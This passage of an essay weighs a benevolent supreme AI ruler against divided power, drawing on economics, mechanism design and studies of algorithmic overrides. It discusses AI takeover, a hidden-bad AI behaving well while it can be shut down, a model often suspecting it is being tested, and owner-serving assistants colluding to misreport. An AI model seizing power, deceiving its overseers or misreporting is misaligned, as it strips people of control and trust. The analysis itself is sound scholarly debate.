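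Economists also disagree about whether autocrats matter more than democratic leaders. *Leadership or luck?* (Berry and Fowler, 2021) used a different test and found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. But Easterly and Pennings found that non-democratic leaders were no more likely than democratic ones to have a statistically significant effect.

These rulers did not come to power because of their goodwill, and most had rivals to fear, so their record can't settle how a benevolent AI would govern. But if Jones and Olken are right, who rules matters more when little restrains the ruler, and a supreme AI would be the least restrained ruler of all. Recovering from a bad AI ruler would also be harder. China and Mozambique changed course after their rulers died, but an AI need not die. People could see that Mozambique was doing badly partly by comparing it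 with more successful countries, and under a world ruler there would be no other country to compare with.

### Values that change

A ruler who gets all the facts right may still serve the wrong ends. In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, the psychology researcher Miya Perry (2023) argues that asking how to align an AI with human values assumes that those values are universal and that somebody can work them out. She thinks people's stated values come from experience, culture, social strategies and "not a little trauma". People who believe they fully understand their values will be surprised by how they behave in a sufficiently new environment.

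One of Perry's examples is a person who keeps seeking out harsh, judgmental friends in an unconscious attempt to win their parents' love. People have probably told this person many times to find better friends, and kind people may have tried to befriend them without their noticing. If a researcher asked someone with a similar pattern about their values, they might sincerely say they want to feel safe, loved and protected, but pursuing those wishes as the person understood them would still harm that person. Perry bases this on ten years of helping people examine their beliefs and decisions, and she offers examples rather than systematic data.

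Yudkowsky designed coherent extrapolated volition for cases like this, and his AI would presumably conclude that the person really wanted kinder friends. Perry's claim about new environments is harder to answer. Suppose a young woman could become a nun or a surgeon, and in either life she would be contented, fully informed and glad not to have chosen the other. What she "would want" then depends on which life the AI imagines for her. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to leave people's options open in such cases, so it would have less to do the more often Perry is right.

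The pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension (2023) reposted Perry's essay on LessWrong as *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*. One reader suggested telling the AI to take care of some things, such as stopping people from murdering and torturing each other, and leave them free to decide the rest. The reader added that even this would require an AI with more power than all the people who wanted to murder or torture.

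That list of forbidden harms would also have to change over time. Until 1991, English courts held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. An AI given its instructions a century ago might have dismissed every wife's complaint to protect the privacy of marriage. A good AI would revise its list as moral views changed, but it alone would decide which changes were improvements.

### Having things decided for you

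Perry also believes that projects to protect people from their own incompetence will reduce their agency, whether or not anyone intends it. Her mundane examples include getting stuck behind a driverless car that is too timid to make a legal right turn on red, and asking ChatGPT about history and getting a patronising lecture.

She would prefer AI that helps people see more of their own options. She imagines a chatbot for Jimmy, who comes home from an evening with friends and types that everything sucks. The chatbot asks what "everything" is. Jimmy says a girl didn't laugh at his jokes, and the chatbot asks for five or six other times when he felt the same way. Gradually, Jimmy recognizes a pattern in his thinking, the idea that he isn't worth people's time, and it affects him much less. The chatbot only asks questions and helps him notice what his answers have in common, so it doesn't need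 to know what is good for him.

Mill predicted that people would become passive under a good despot, which is one reason to want such help instead of a ruler. But a benevolent AI could watch for signs of passivity and give people more to decide. It would have a harder time answering someone who wants to decide for himself regardless of the effects. Even if it always booked the old man's dental appointments at the right time, he might still want it to ask him first, because the decision is about his own body.

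People hand over many decisions without minding. Few want a say in how much chlorine goes into their tap water. They probably care more about choices that shape their lives, such as whom to marry or what work to do, and probably mind handing over a decision less if they can take it back. A supreme AI could leave the important choices to people, but it would decide whether they could take back the rest.

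Another reader of the repost argued that a truly benevolent ruler would immediately use its power to give people far more control over their own lives. The gears to ascension replied that if a good ruler would start by giving up its rule, it is better to build an AI that was never meant to rule, since most attempts to build a benevolent ruler would probably produce one that wasn't benevolent. That risk is a good reason not to build a ruler if there is an alternative. But the reader thought a central authority was probably the only practical way to distribute such powerful technology fairly and peacefully. The gears to ascension preferred to give everyone a copy of an AI that outsiders could audit, and to let people link their copies together for mutual protection.

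### Whether a supreme agency could stay in one piece

*God Hates Singletons*, an essay in the magazine Palladium, makes a different kind of objection. It argues that a supreme AI could not last, because no agency can hold supreme power and also keep its unity and its values. A singleton has to do both. If its "us-west" and "us-east" data centres fought each other, the outcome would depend on which was stronger, whatever values they had started with. This requirement follows from the idea of a single decision-making agency, but the rest of the argument depends on claims about how agencies behave.

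Palladium first claims that every value system undermines itself by succeeding. Americans had a fairly clear concept of liberty in the 18th century, but liberty then changed the country so much that the concept no longer clearly fits. A superintelligence would change the world far faster, and even the concept of a human person might become obsolete. The liberty example shows that people have to revise their concepts, but not that they must abandon what they cared about. For example, people who loved whales kept loving them after biologists decided that whales were not fish.

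The next claim is that a supreme agency would split into factions because it would need to divide its work and try out rival plans. It might, for instance, have to build both an industrial technology and a more organic one to find out which was better, and the two would then compete for space and resources. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities likewise have conflicting interests even when they agree on ultimate values. Fear of outside enemies makes such factions cooperate in an ordinary state, but a supreme agency would have no outside enemies. Its factions would therefore try to break free and would sometimes go to war, destroying any value that didn't help them win.

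This generalises from human organisations, and it has some force, since government departments do fight over budgets. But officials have their own careers and salaries, while two copies of the same AI might have no private interests. Copies that did different jobs for a long time might drift apart, but Palladium gives no evidence about whether they would, or how soon. The timing matters because a singleton that broke up after ten thousand years would still have outlasted every government in history.

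Palladium finally suggests that mathematics may make the problem insoluble, and mentions four results. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic and clearly specified rules leaves some arithmetical questions undecided and can't prove its own consistency. Alfred Tarski proved that such a system can't define truth for its own language. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will stop running. Martin Löb proved that a system of this kind can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true" only when it can prove *S*. An AI that reasoned by formal proof therefore couldn't certify in advance that everything its copies might prove would be true.

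Palladium calls these results only "suggestive", but even that overstates them. They rule out methods that would work in every case, but engineers can still prove useful things about particular programs, and an AI could choose to delegate only to programs it had checked. Löb's theorem can even help with one of the essay's examples, in which two AIs try to prove that they will cooperate with each other. Suppose each can read the other's code, and each will cooperate if it finds a proof that the other will. Let *S* be the statement that both cooperate. If *S* has a proof, each AI will eventually find it and cooperate, so *S* is true. The proof system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true". By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *S*, and the two AIs cooperate.

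Today's AIs are trained networks that don't work by formal proof, and the example doesn't show whether their values would stay the same. Palladium also cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky spent two decades looking for a design with provably stable values and didn't find one. This is good evidence that the problem is hard, but not that it is impossible.

Even a moderate risk of a split should worry defenders of a singleton. If a supreme AI disarmed everyone else and then broke up, people would be caught between warring factions far more powerful than themselves. Pluralists can use this warning without accepting the Palladium essay's outlook, which treats war and death as part of a natural order that may well be good, or its conclusion that AI will cause human extinction if it works.

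### Whether anyone may take such power

Some pluralists think that taking supreme power would be wrong even if it lasted and people liked the results. They sometimes compare such power to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even well-meaning users. A takeover would abruptly deprive every country, organisation and person of the power to shape their own future. Trying to persuade people to share one's aims, or getting rich by selling them things they want, doesn't do this in the same way. A broad coalition of countries might have a better claim to build such an AI than one company, but only if their citizens agreed, and the technology might advance too fast for anyone to ask them.

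The comparison with the Ring works better for human rulers than for an AI. People behave well partly because they depend on others who are about as powerful as they are, and a supreme ruler no longer does. An AI whose kindness never came from that dependence might stay kind after gaining supreme power.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. By that standard, nobody would be free under even a kind supreme AI if it could overrule them at will, however rarely it did so. Defenders can reply that people already live at the mercy of a few governments that could start a nuclear war, and that one reliable master might be better than several dangerous ones. But when there are several, people can sometimes play one off against another, or leave.

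In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how anyone should treat those whose values differ from their own. Clippy is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and it kills everyone to use their atoms. Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power would also kill everyone, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. Both lack niceness, which includes giving some weight to what others want just because they want it.

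Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people whose favourite hobby is making paperclips, which they store in their garages. Their neighbours may think this a waste, but in a liberal society it is none of the neighbours' business. He calls a preference about what others do in their own space a "meddling preference". A ruler who wants the best possible world will tend to have many of these, because what happens in people's garages is part of the world.

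Carlsmith doesn't think these boundaries are absolute. Others may intervene to stop somebody torturing a child at home, and some human-rights abuses justify crossing a national border. Such interventions are often justified because they prevent another violation. By that standard, an AI could use force to stop someone from building an easy bomb, but not to improve a harmless life it considered badly spent. This would allow something like the limited enforcer that Bostrom's argument supports. Carlsmith also admits that respecting boundaries isn't enough for a good future. If the paperclip-makers peacefully acquired nearly all the resources within reach and turned them into paperclips, he would consider it a catastrophic waste.

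A commenter replied that people value personal freedom, so an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated volition would respect it. Carlsmith's essay partly answers this. Suppose a man's mother is drowning, and he asks a genie for advice instead of saving her. The genie may correctly tell him that he should have saved her, but by then she is dead. Similarly, an AI that took over the world to find out what people wanted might discover that they hadn't wanted it to take over. It could then give the power back, but it would still have wronged them.

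### When nobody can be sure the AI is kind

All these objections have taken the AI's good intentions for granted, but in practice somebody would have to decide whether to trust it. Suppose that a kind supreme AI would be worth 100, a bad one −1,000, and a world of many powers 20. If *p* is the probability that the AI is kind, giving it supreme power is the better bet when

100*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*) > 20

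which means that *p* must be above about 93%. If a world of many powers is likely to destroy itself and is worth −500, it is enough for *p* to be above about 45%. These values are invented, but they show why two people who trust an AI equally might disagree about whether it should rule.

Developers do not claim they can verify an AI's motives with that sort of confidence. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells them not to undermine human oversight even if they are convinced that doing so would be good. One reason it gives is that people cannot yet understand and verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough. In February 2026, the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had declined to formally assess whether the model was aligned. Apollo had found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests,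 but the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much from its conduct without substantial further work.

An AI with bad intentions would have good reason to behave well while its developers could shut it down. If it is as likely as a kind AI to pass a test, the result leaves *p* unchanged. Researchers may learn more by studying what happens inside the network, which is probably harder to fake. But even an AI that is sincerely kind under supervision has never had supreme power, and nobody can test it by granting that power temporarily, because they couldn't be sure of getting it back.

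*The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that a singleton is a single point of failure. The surveillance and control it needs could produce a dictatorship if control of the system were ever corrupted, whether a human or an AI held it. A kind supreme AI would therefore have to stay kind, and prevent anyone else from taking control of it, for as long as it ruled.

Dividing power among many AIs protects people from one AI's flaws only if the others don't share them. If ten companies train their systems on similar data with similar methods, the same hidden flaw may appear in all ten. Supporters of divided power therefore need AIs that differ from one another, and they still have to prevent the coordination failures that make a single supreme AI attractive.

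## Will people tell a benevolent ruler the truth?

A benevolent AI would have trouble checking what people told it, much as people may be unable to check its motives. Suppose it has a hundred emergency dental appointments to give out this week, and it asks everyone with toothache to rate their pain from 0 to 10. It wants to help the people in most pain, so it gives the appointments to those with the highest ratings. Anyone who wants an appointment therefore has a reason to say 10, and once enough people do, the AI can't use the ratings to work out who is in most pain. An uncaring ruler who ignored the ratings would probably get more honest ones, since nobody could gain by exaggerating.

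An AI's benevolence doesn't ensure that people will tell it the truth, because an AI that cares about everyone will sometimes use what one person says to benefit someone else. Suppose it decides which dental patients to treat first by asking how much pain they are in. Each patient would like to come first. Some will answer truthfully out of conscience, but they will lose their places to those who exaggerate. How much a tooth hurts is private information, which means that one party knows it and another cannot check it. The economist Roger Myerson observed in *Fundamental theory of institutions* (2009) that nobody should expect people to reveal such information honestly if it will count against them.

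### Honest reports to a trusted centre

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies which rules lead people to reveal what they know. Its founder was Leonid Hurwicz, who found Kirzner's case for the market "not proven". Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, describes Hurwicz as taking up Hayek's challenge to compare institutions by how well they communicate dispersed knowledge. Hurwicz defined a mechanism as a game in which people send messages to one another or to a centre, and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. An auction is a mechanism, and so is the AI's system of pain ratings. In 1972 he added the idea that a mechanism is incentive-compatible if each person does best by reporting truthfully.

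Myerson gives an example with a trustworthy mediator. A seller owns an object that is worth either $0 or $80 to him and either $20 or $100 to a buyer. Each possibility is equally likely, and each person knows only their own value. The mediator asks both for their values in confidence, recommends a trade whenever the buyer reports the higher value, and sets the price halfway between the two reports. If the object is worth nothing to the seller and he admits it, he gets $10 or $50, for an average of $30. If he claims it is worth $80, he sells only to a buyer who values it at $100, but the price is $90, so he averages $45 and does better by lying.

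The mediator can remove the temptation by making the lie riskier. When only one of the two reports being keen, the mediator allows the trade only five times in six. The price is $20 if the seller is the keen one and $80 if the buyer is. The keen seller now averages $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. But one time in twelve, the mediator blocks a trade that would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off. Myerson shows that any plan both people would accept, with no money from outside, fails at least this often.

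A result called the revelation principle shows that anything people can achieve under some set of rules, they could also achieve by reporting honestly to a trusted centre. Suppose people in some institution act as cleverly as they can, lying whenever it benefits them. A trusted centre could instead ask everyone for the truth, work out how each person would have lied, and give them the outcome those lies would have produced. Nobody would gain by lying to the centre, because it already acts on the lies that would serve them best. So if an outcome can't be achieved through honest reports to such a centre, no other institution can achieve it either, including haggling and auctions.

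This means that people's dishonesty alone need not make a central AI do worse than a market. But replacing the mediator in the theory with a benevolent superintelligence would not recover the lost trades, because that mediator is already trustworthy and able to calculate anything.

Kindness might even be a handicap, because the mediator has to block some trades that honest reports have shown would do good, and a kind AI would tend to let them through. If people expected it to do that, keen sellers would go back to claiming $80. The AI would therefore have to commit in advance to blocking some good trades.

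### A piano and a gap of $250

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), illustrates the general problem with the possible sale of a piano. Erika owns the piano and Peter might buy it. It is worth *v* to Peter, and giving it up would cost Erika *c*. Each figure is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars, and neither person knows the other's. A trade is worthwhile when *v* is greater than *c*, and the gain is then *v* − *c*. If every worthwhile trade took place, the gain would average 1/6, or about $167, over all such pairs of people.

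A ruler could get honest reports by subsidizing the trade. When *v* is greater than *c*, Peter gets the piano and pays *c*, while Erika receives *v*. Peter's report then affects whether he gets the piano but never what he pays for it, so he has no reason to lie, and neither does Erika. But the ruler has to supply the difference, *v* − *c*. On average that costs 1/6, which is as much as the whole gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no smaller average subsidy would work if both people are free to stay out. Peter and Erika could also defraud the ruler by agreeing to report 1 and 0 and splitting the $1,000 subsidy.

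Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades have to fail. If a rule lets buyers with value *v* trade, every buyer with a higher value is tempted to pretend that his value is *v*, and the rule must leave him extra profit to keep him honest. Such buyers make up a share 1 − *v* of all buyers, so each trade of this kind costs the rule 1 − *v* in profits for others. Letting sellers with cost *c* trade similarly costs *c*, because a share *c* of sellers have lower costs and could pretend theirs were higher. The gains from trade have to pay for all these profits. So on average, over the trades that take place,

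*v* − *c* ≥ (1 − *v*) + *c*

The right-hand side equals 1 − (*v* − *c*), so the average gain per trade must be at least 1/2. If every worthwhile trade went ahead, the average would be 1/3. The ruler can raise it by refusing trades with small gains. If it allows only those with a gain of at least *g*, the average is (1 + 2*g*)/3, which reaches 1/2 when *g* is 1/4. The best rule therefore lets Peter buy the piano only if he values it at least $250 more than Erika does. The gain over all pairs, including those that don't trade, then averages 9/64, or about $141, compared with $167 if every worthwhile trade went ahead. The rule prevents 44% of the worthwhile trades but loses only 16% of the gain, because the trades it prevents have the smallest gains.

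Two people can do equally well without any ruler. In a double auction, Peter and Erika each name a price, and they trade halfway between the two if his is higher. Erika gains by naming a little more than *c*, because she loses only the deals that would have brought her almost nothing and gets a better price in all the others. Peter names a little less than *v* for the same reason. In one equilibrium he names 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and she names 2*c*/3 + 1/4, so they trade exactly when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that the auction also has worse equilibria. An AI might help people settle on the good one, but it could not improve on that one merely by mediating. A textbook chapter, *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, points out that a third party changes nothing unless it contributes money.

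The theorem assumes that knowing Peter's value doesn't help predict Erika's, that both care only about their average profit, and that each can refuse to take part after learning his or her own value. It also assumes that the ranges of their possible values overlap and have no gaps. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade.

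How much a ruler loses also depends on the case. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best voluntary rule without a subsidy always secures at least half of the full gain, but in some cases hardly more than half. Many papers cited in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* find that the loss shrinks towards zero as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. Private information would therefore do little harm in a large rice market, but more when a brother and sister each exaggerate how hard it would be to look after their father, because there are not many other siblings competing to do it.

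### What compulsion adds

Peter and Erika could refuse to take part, but a ruler can take that choice away. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, showed that a central agency can then obtain honest reports and efficient decisions without a subsidy. Their method charges each person for the average effect of his report on the others, and the people themselves supply all the money. For the piano, one version moves it to Peter whenever *v* is greater than *c* and makes him pay Erika

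1/4 + (*v*² − *c*²)/2

whether he gets the piano or not. A negative answer means that Erika pays him. Suppose Erika is honest and Peter reports some number *r*. He gets the piano with probability *r* and pays 1/12 + *r*²/2 on average, so his expected profit is *vr* − *r*²/2 − 1/12. This is highest when *r* equals *v*, so Peter does best by telling the truth. The same reasoning applies to Erika, and together they get the whole 1/6.

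But an honest Peter's expected profit is *v*²/2 − 1/12, which is negative whenever *v* is below about 0.41. If he has no use for a piano, he can expect to lose about $83. Roughly four in ten buyers and four in ten sellers would refuse to take part if they could, a weakness of the method that Myerson and Satterthwaite point out. The least interested buyer and the least willing seller can each expect to lose 1/12, which adds up to the 1/6 that the ruler would otherwise have had to provide.

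A defender of central power can reply that the ruler is only holding Peter and Erika to a bargain they would have accepted before learning their own values, when each would have expected to gain 1/12. This is a reasonable defence when the same people are sometimes buyers and sometimes sellers, so that their losses and gains even out. It is weaker for someone who has never wanted a piano and never will, because he could never have expected a gain.

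The method also assumes that everyone knows how other people's values are distributed and expects others to be honest. It treats a dollar as equally important to everyone, which a benevolent AI could hardly do, since losing $83 would be a nuisance to one person and cost another several weeks' food.

A ruler who can decide who owns what may avoid the problem in other ways. In Myerson's example with the mediator, a fixed price of $50 would lead to every worthwhile trade if the person who values the object at $20 or $100 had owned it at the start. A ruler can also remove an informed person's reason to lie. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns 240 if it succeeds. Its chance of success is 1/2 under a competent manager and 1/4 under an incompetent one, so it is worth starting only if the manager is competent. If the state pays managers the same wage whatever happens, they have no reason to lie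 about their ability. When private lenders compete to finance projects, they leave some of the profit to the manager, so incompetent managers want to pass for competent ones. Myerson counts the state's ability to remove this incentive as a possible advantage of socialism.

The advantage disappears once effort is hidden as well. Suppose a competent manager can gain 30 by misusing his position, which lowers the chance of success from 1/2 to 1/4. To deter him, the state has to pay him at least 120 for success, because behaving well raises his chance of being paid by only 1/4. On average he then collects 60, while the project makes only 20. An incompetent manager could expect 30 from the same contract, so he has a reason to lie. The state could instead draft managers against their will and punish them severely for failure, which would leave it the full 20. Myerson calls this "a terrible solution",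 and a benevolent AI would presumably agree. It might do better by giving managers a stake in the outcome or leaving the choice to them.

### Checking one report against another

A ruler needs less compulsion if it can check what people say, even imperfectly. The economists Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how useful a mere correlation can be for this. Suppose a river floods part of a town, and the AI wants to give $3,000 to every flooded household. Whether a house flooded or stayed dry, there is an 80% chance that the house next door did the same. The AI attaches a bet to every claim. The claimant gets an extra $1,000 if the neighbour also reports a flood and loses $4,000 if the neighbour doesn't.

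For a flooded household, the bet is worth 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 4,000 = 0 on average, so the household still expects $3,000 in aid. For a dry household, it is worth 0.2 × 1,000 − 0.8 × 4,000 = −3,000, which cancels the aid. If the bet were slightly larger, lying would lose money on average. The size of the bet depends on how reliable the AI's clue is.

| Chance that the clue is right | Bonus if it supports the claim | Penalty if it doesn't | What an honest but unlucky household ends up with |
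|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | $13,500 | $16,500 | −$13,500 |
| 80% | $1,000 | $4,000 | −$1,000 |
| 99% | $31 | $3,031 | −$31 |

In theory, even a very weak clue is enough, since the AI can always increase the payments and penalties. This result assumes that people can pay any penalty, don't mind risk and don't collude, and that everyone knows how strong the correlation is. But with a 55% clue, 45% of honest claimants would owe $13,500, which a family that has just lost its furniture cannot pay. And if two neighbours who weren't flooded both claim that they were, each collects $4,000.

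Crémer and McLean showed that a seller at an auction who attaches suitable bets can leave bidders with no profit on average, just as if he had known from the start what each would pay. People normally profit from private information, as keen buyers had to under the rule for the piano. A ruler who can check reports no longer has to leave people that profit. A kind ruler might do so anyway, but people would be relying on its kindness.

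Better instruments reduce the problems with both the bets and the collusion. A water gauge in each street might be right 99% of the time, and its readings don't depend on what neighbours agree to report. With readings that accurate, the AI might drop the bets and send an inspector to the few doubtful houses.

### A billion prices

Even honest people might have too much to report. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, assumed that everyone tells the truth and asked how much information people must communicate to find the best way to divide a set of items. The value of one item can depend on which others a person gets, so a person might value every bundle of items differently. Thirty items make 2³⁰ − 1 bundles, more than a billion.

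Pricing each item separately doesn't always avoid this, even though Hayek's tin users needed to know only one number. Suppose a hall has two rooms. A wedding party would pay $300 for both and nothing for one, while a chess club would pay $200 for either room and has no use for a second. The best plan gives both rooms to the wedding party. To keep the club away, each room must cost at least $200, but then the pair costs at least $400 and the wedding party leaves too. The manager needs a separate price for the pair, such as $300.

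Nisan and Segal proved that any procedure certain to find the best allocation must also find a set of prices that supports it. In the worst case, this means a price for every bundle, and perhaps different prices for different people. The result applies to auctions and bazaars as well as planners, so it favors neither side. But it weakens the hope that a market can always do with a few numbers what a planner would need billions of numbers to do. Accepting less than the best allocation doesn't necessarily reduce the communication needed. With two people, just guaranteeing a better result than selling all the items as one lot can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

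Nisan and Segal thought no human or machine could handle a billion numbers. Machines now can, since a billion numbers take up about four gigabytes, which a home internet connection can carry in minutes. But every extra item doubles the total, and with 60 items, a machine sending a billion numbers a second would need about 36 years. People also don't have a billion valuations in their heads, so an AI that needed them would have to work out most of them itself.

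The worst case may also be rare. If the items are substitutes, like similar flats in one street, a price for each is enough, and people can find those prices fairly quickly. If the items are identical, a few short messages produce a nearly perfect allocation. An AI that already knew roughly what people wanted could ask only about the bundles that might matter, though a good auctioneer could do the same. The result is therefore a strong objection to promising the best allocation in every case, but a weak one to an AI that aims only to do well in most cases.

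### Watching instead of asking

A central AI could rely less on what people say and more on what they do. Someone with a bad toothache chews on one side, sleeps poorly and buys painkillers. But once people know that buying painkillers leads to a dental appointment, some will buy painkillers they don't need.

Faking behaviour usually takes more effort than lying, so behaviour is better evidence. Few people will live on soup for a week to fake a bad toothache if all they need is an ordinary check-up. But the effort that does go into faking is wasted, whereas a false harvest report in a planned economy takes little effort to write. Suppose the AI keeps a bus route open only if enough people use it, and the route is worth $200 a year to each resident. Residents who think their own trips might save it will make pointless journeys costing up to $200 a year each.

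More intrusive monitoring would remove the problem. If the AI could read Peter's and Erika's values directly, it could propose a price between them and never miss a worthwhile trade. This would improve on the best voluntary rule by 1/6 − 9/64, or about $26 for each pair. Most people would probably pay more than that to stop an AI from reading their minds. A gauge in the street after a flood intrudes much less and prevents larger mistakes. So monitoring has to be justified separately for each kind of decision, and the case for it will often be weak where the stakes are small and the facts are personal.

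Honesty also requires some privacy. Myerson's mediator takes each report in confidence. If the seller knew before reporting that the buyer was keen, he could make about $67 on average by falsely claiming that the object was worth $80 to him, compared with $50 by telling the truth. An AI might keep such secrets better than a human official, and could delete each report immediately after using it, but people would still have to believe that it did.

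### Assistants that report for their owners

People may soon let their own AIs do much of their reporting. Many people now tell the truth partly because they haven't worked out which lie would benefit them, or would be embarrassed to lie. An assistant that served only its owner would have neither reason to be honest. Peter is unlikely to work out for himself that he should offer 2*v*/3 + 1/12 for the piano, but his assistant could do it instantly. Rules that work tolerably well because few people exploit them might then fail.

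Rules that really are incentive-compatible might work better with assistants than they do now. A suspicious person may lie even when honesty would serve him best, but an assistant that could find every profitable lie could also tell when there were none. However, most such rules assume that people act separately. After a flood, the assistants of a thousand dry households could agree within seconds to claim together, and the AI's bets would pay them all. Independent evidence such as the gauge is more important when assistants can communicate so easily.

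People can also choose their assistants strategically. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) gives an invented example in which two parties each pick an AI to bargain over a contract. Each can choose an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second party can add a tool that looks up market prices and strengthens its bargaining position. Each does best with a cheap model whatever the other picks, and the second also does best with the tool, so both end up with a payoff of 3.90. If both had chosen expensive models and no tool, they would have received 3.91 and 4.23.

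A mediator could improve the total by banning the tool. Both parties would still choose cheap models, but their payoffs would be 4.62 and 3.85, for a total of 8.47 instead of 7.80. The second party would be slightly worse off, so it might oppose the ban. These assistants bargain with each other rather than report to a ruler, but the same incentive applies. If the central AI rations appointments by reported pain, people will prefer whichever assistant describes their pain most movingly.

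The central AI could respond by allowing only assistants it has inspected and found honest. Software is easier to inspect than people, and an honest assistant would not invent better lies than its owner could. But Erika could still lie to her assistant, which would unknowingly pass the lie on. And if the ruler decided which assistants people could have, they would lose an adviser that took their side when their interests conflicted with the ruler's plans.

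## What people on the spot know that a central algorithm does not

Even if everybody answered honestly, a central AI would learn only what it asked about or recorded. Sceptics expect people on the spot to know more. Researchers can test this in organisations that let staff overrule an algorithm's recommendations. Overruling should improve results if staff have useful information that the algorithm lacks, and worsen them if staff are acting out of habit, prejudice or overconfidence.

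### How to score an override

Comparing cases where staff followed the algorithm with cases where they overruled it may not show whether they knew something it missed, because the decision often determines which outcomes anyone can observe. An American bail judge, for example, decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and the judge releases 80 but jails 20 he distrusts. People in jail can't miss court, so nobody can tell how many of those 20 would have done so if released. If ten would have, the judge saw something the algorithm missed, but if only two would have, he jailed 18 people needlessly.

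Researchers can partly get around this when chance decides which judge hears a case. Suppose two judges each get a similar group of 100 defendants. The stricter judge releases 60, and 6 of them miss court. The more lenient judge releases 80, and 10 of them miss court. The 20 extra releases led to 4 more missed dates, so those defendants had about a 20% risk of missing court. With many judges, researchers can extend this trend to estimate what would have happened if judges had released everyone. They can then ask whether an algorithm would have made better choices than a given judge while releasing as many people. The estimate becomes less reliable the further it extends beyond the most lenient judges' release rates.

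### Judges, hiring managers and merchants

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed tools for this problem and applied them to real bail decisions. The judges worked in one US city, and the data start in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have. Most of that 90% did no better than if they had picked cases to overrule at random. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness.

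Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the better judges made more use of relevant private information and overreacted less to striking events. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, the researchers looked for an explanation in the case reports, collecting facts such as whether the defendant was homeless or lived out of state, and what a pretrial officer had recommended. These facts were already on record, so a better algorithm could have used them too.

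In a sentencing study described in the same review, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that an offender's race predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's advice. Black offenders got longer sentences. A judge may believe he is acting on local knowledge when he is acting on prejudice, and outside observers can't tell which it is from the override itself.

Hiring has a similar problem with missing outcomes, since a firm never learns how well a rejected applicant would have done. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, dealt with this by comparing managers who often overruled a job test with managers who seldom did, when both had similar applicants. An earlier version of the paper puts the sample at 131 locations of 15 firms, which employed low-skilled service workers. Managers learned whether each applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group, but could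 hire whomever they liked (NBER, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*). Introducing the test made new workers stay about 15% longer. Managers who overruled it more often made worse hires on average.

Length of stay is a narrow measure, since a manager might reasonably prefer an excellent clerk who leaves after a year to a poor one who stays for three. But turnover is expensive in this kind of work, and if managers had been good at spotting loyal workers whom the test missed, those who used their own judgement most should have hired people who stayed longer.

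A field experiment avoids some of these difficulties, because the researchers control where staff can overrule the algorithm. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, reports one at a car-parts retailer. The firm let its merchants overrule a data-driven tool because they might have information that the tool lacked. On average, their overrides cut profitability by nearly 6%, but they raised it for products in their growth stage, which had little sales history for the tool to use.

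Sometimes local staff make better decisions than the centre only because the centre uses its own information badly. Columbia Business School describes an older study of a company whose sales force could adjust the list prices. The researchers estimated that profits could have been up to 27% higher than those the sales force achieved if headquarters had used the information behind its list prices to set a separate price for each market. Nobody tried the new prices, but the estimate suggests that headquarters already had part of what looked like local knowledge.

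These studies all tested systems that are older and much simpler than a central AI would be. A stronger model with the same data should be harder to beat, so the findings weaken the case that the person on the spot usually knows best. But bail and hiring decisions suit an algorithm, because they produce thousands of similar cases and an outcome that is easy to count. And if the 10% minority of judges really do have information unavailable to the algorithm, that is a lot of judges to ignore.

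### Doctors who have seen the patient

Medicine is a better test because doctors often have facts that the software lacks. In an experiment published in 2023, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses their data, which it describes as covering 227 radiologists and 324 chest X-rays. It analyses the part of the experiment in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each combination of information. The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not reliably do so, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and did not account for its predictions being based on the same image they were reading.

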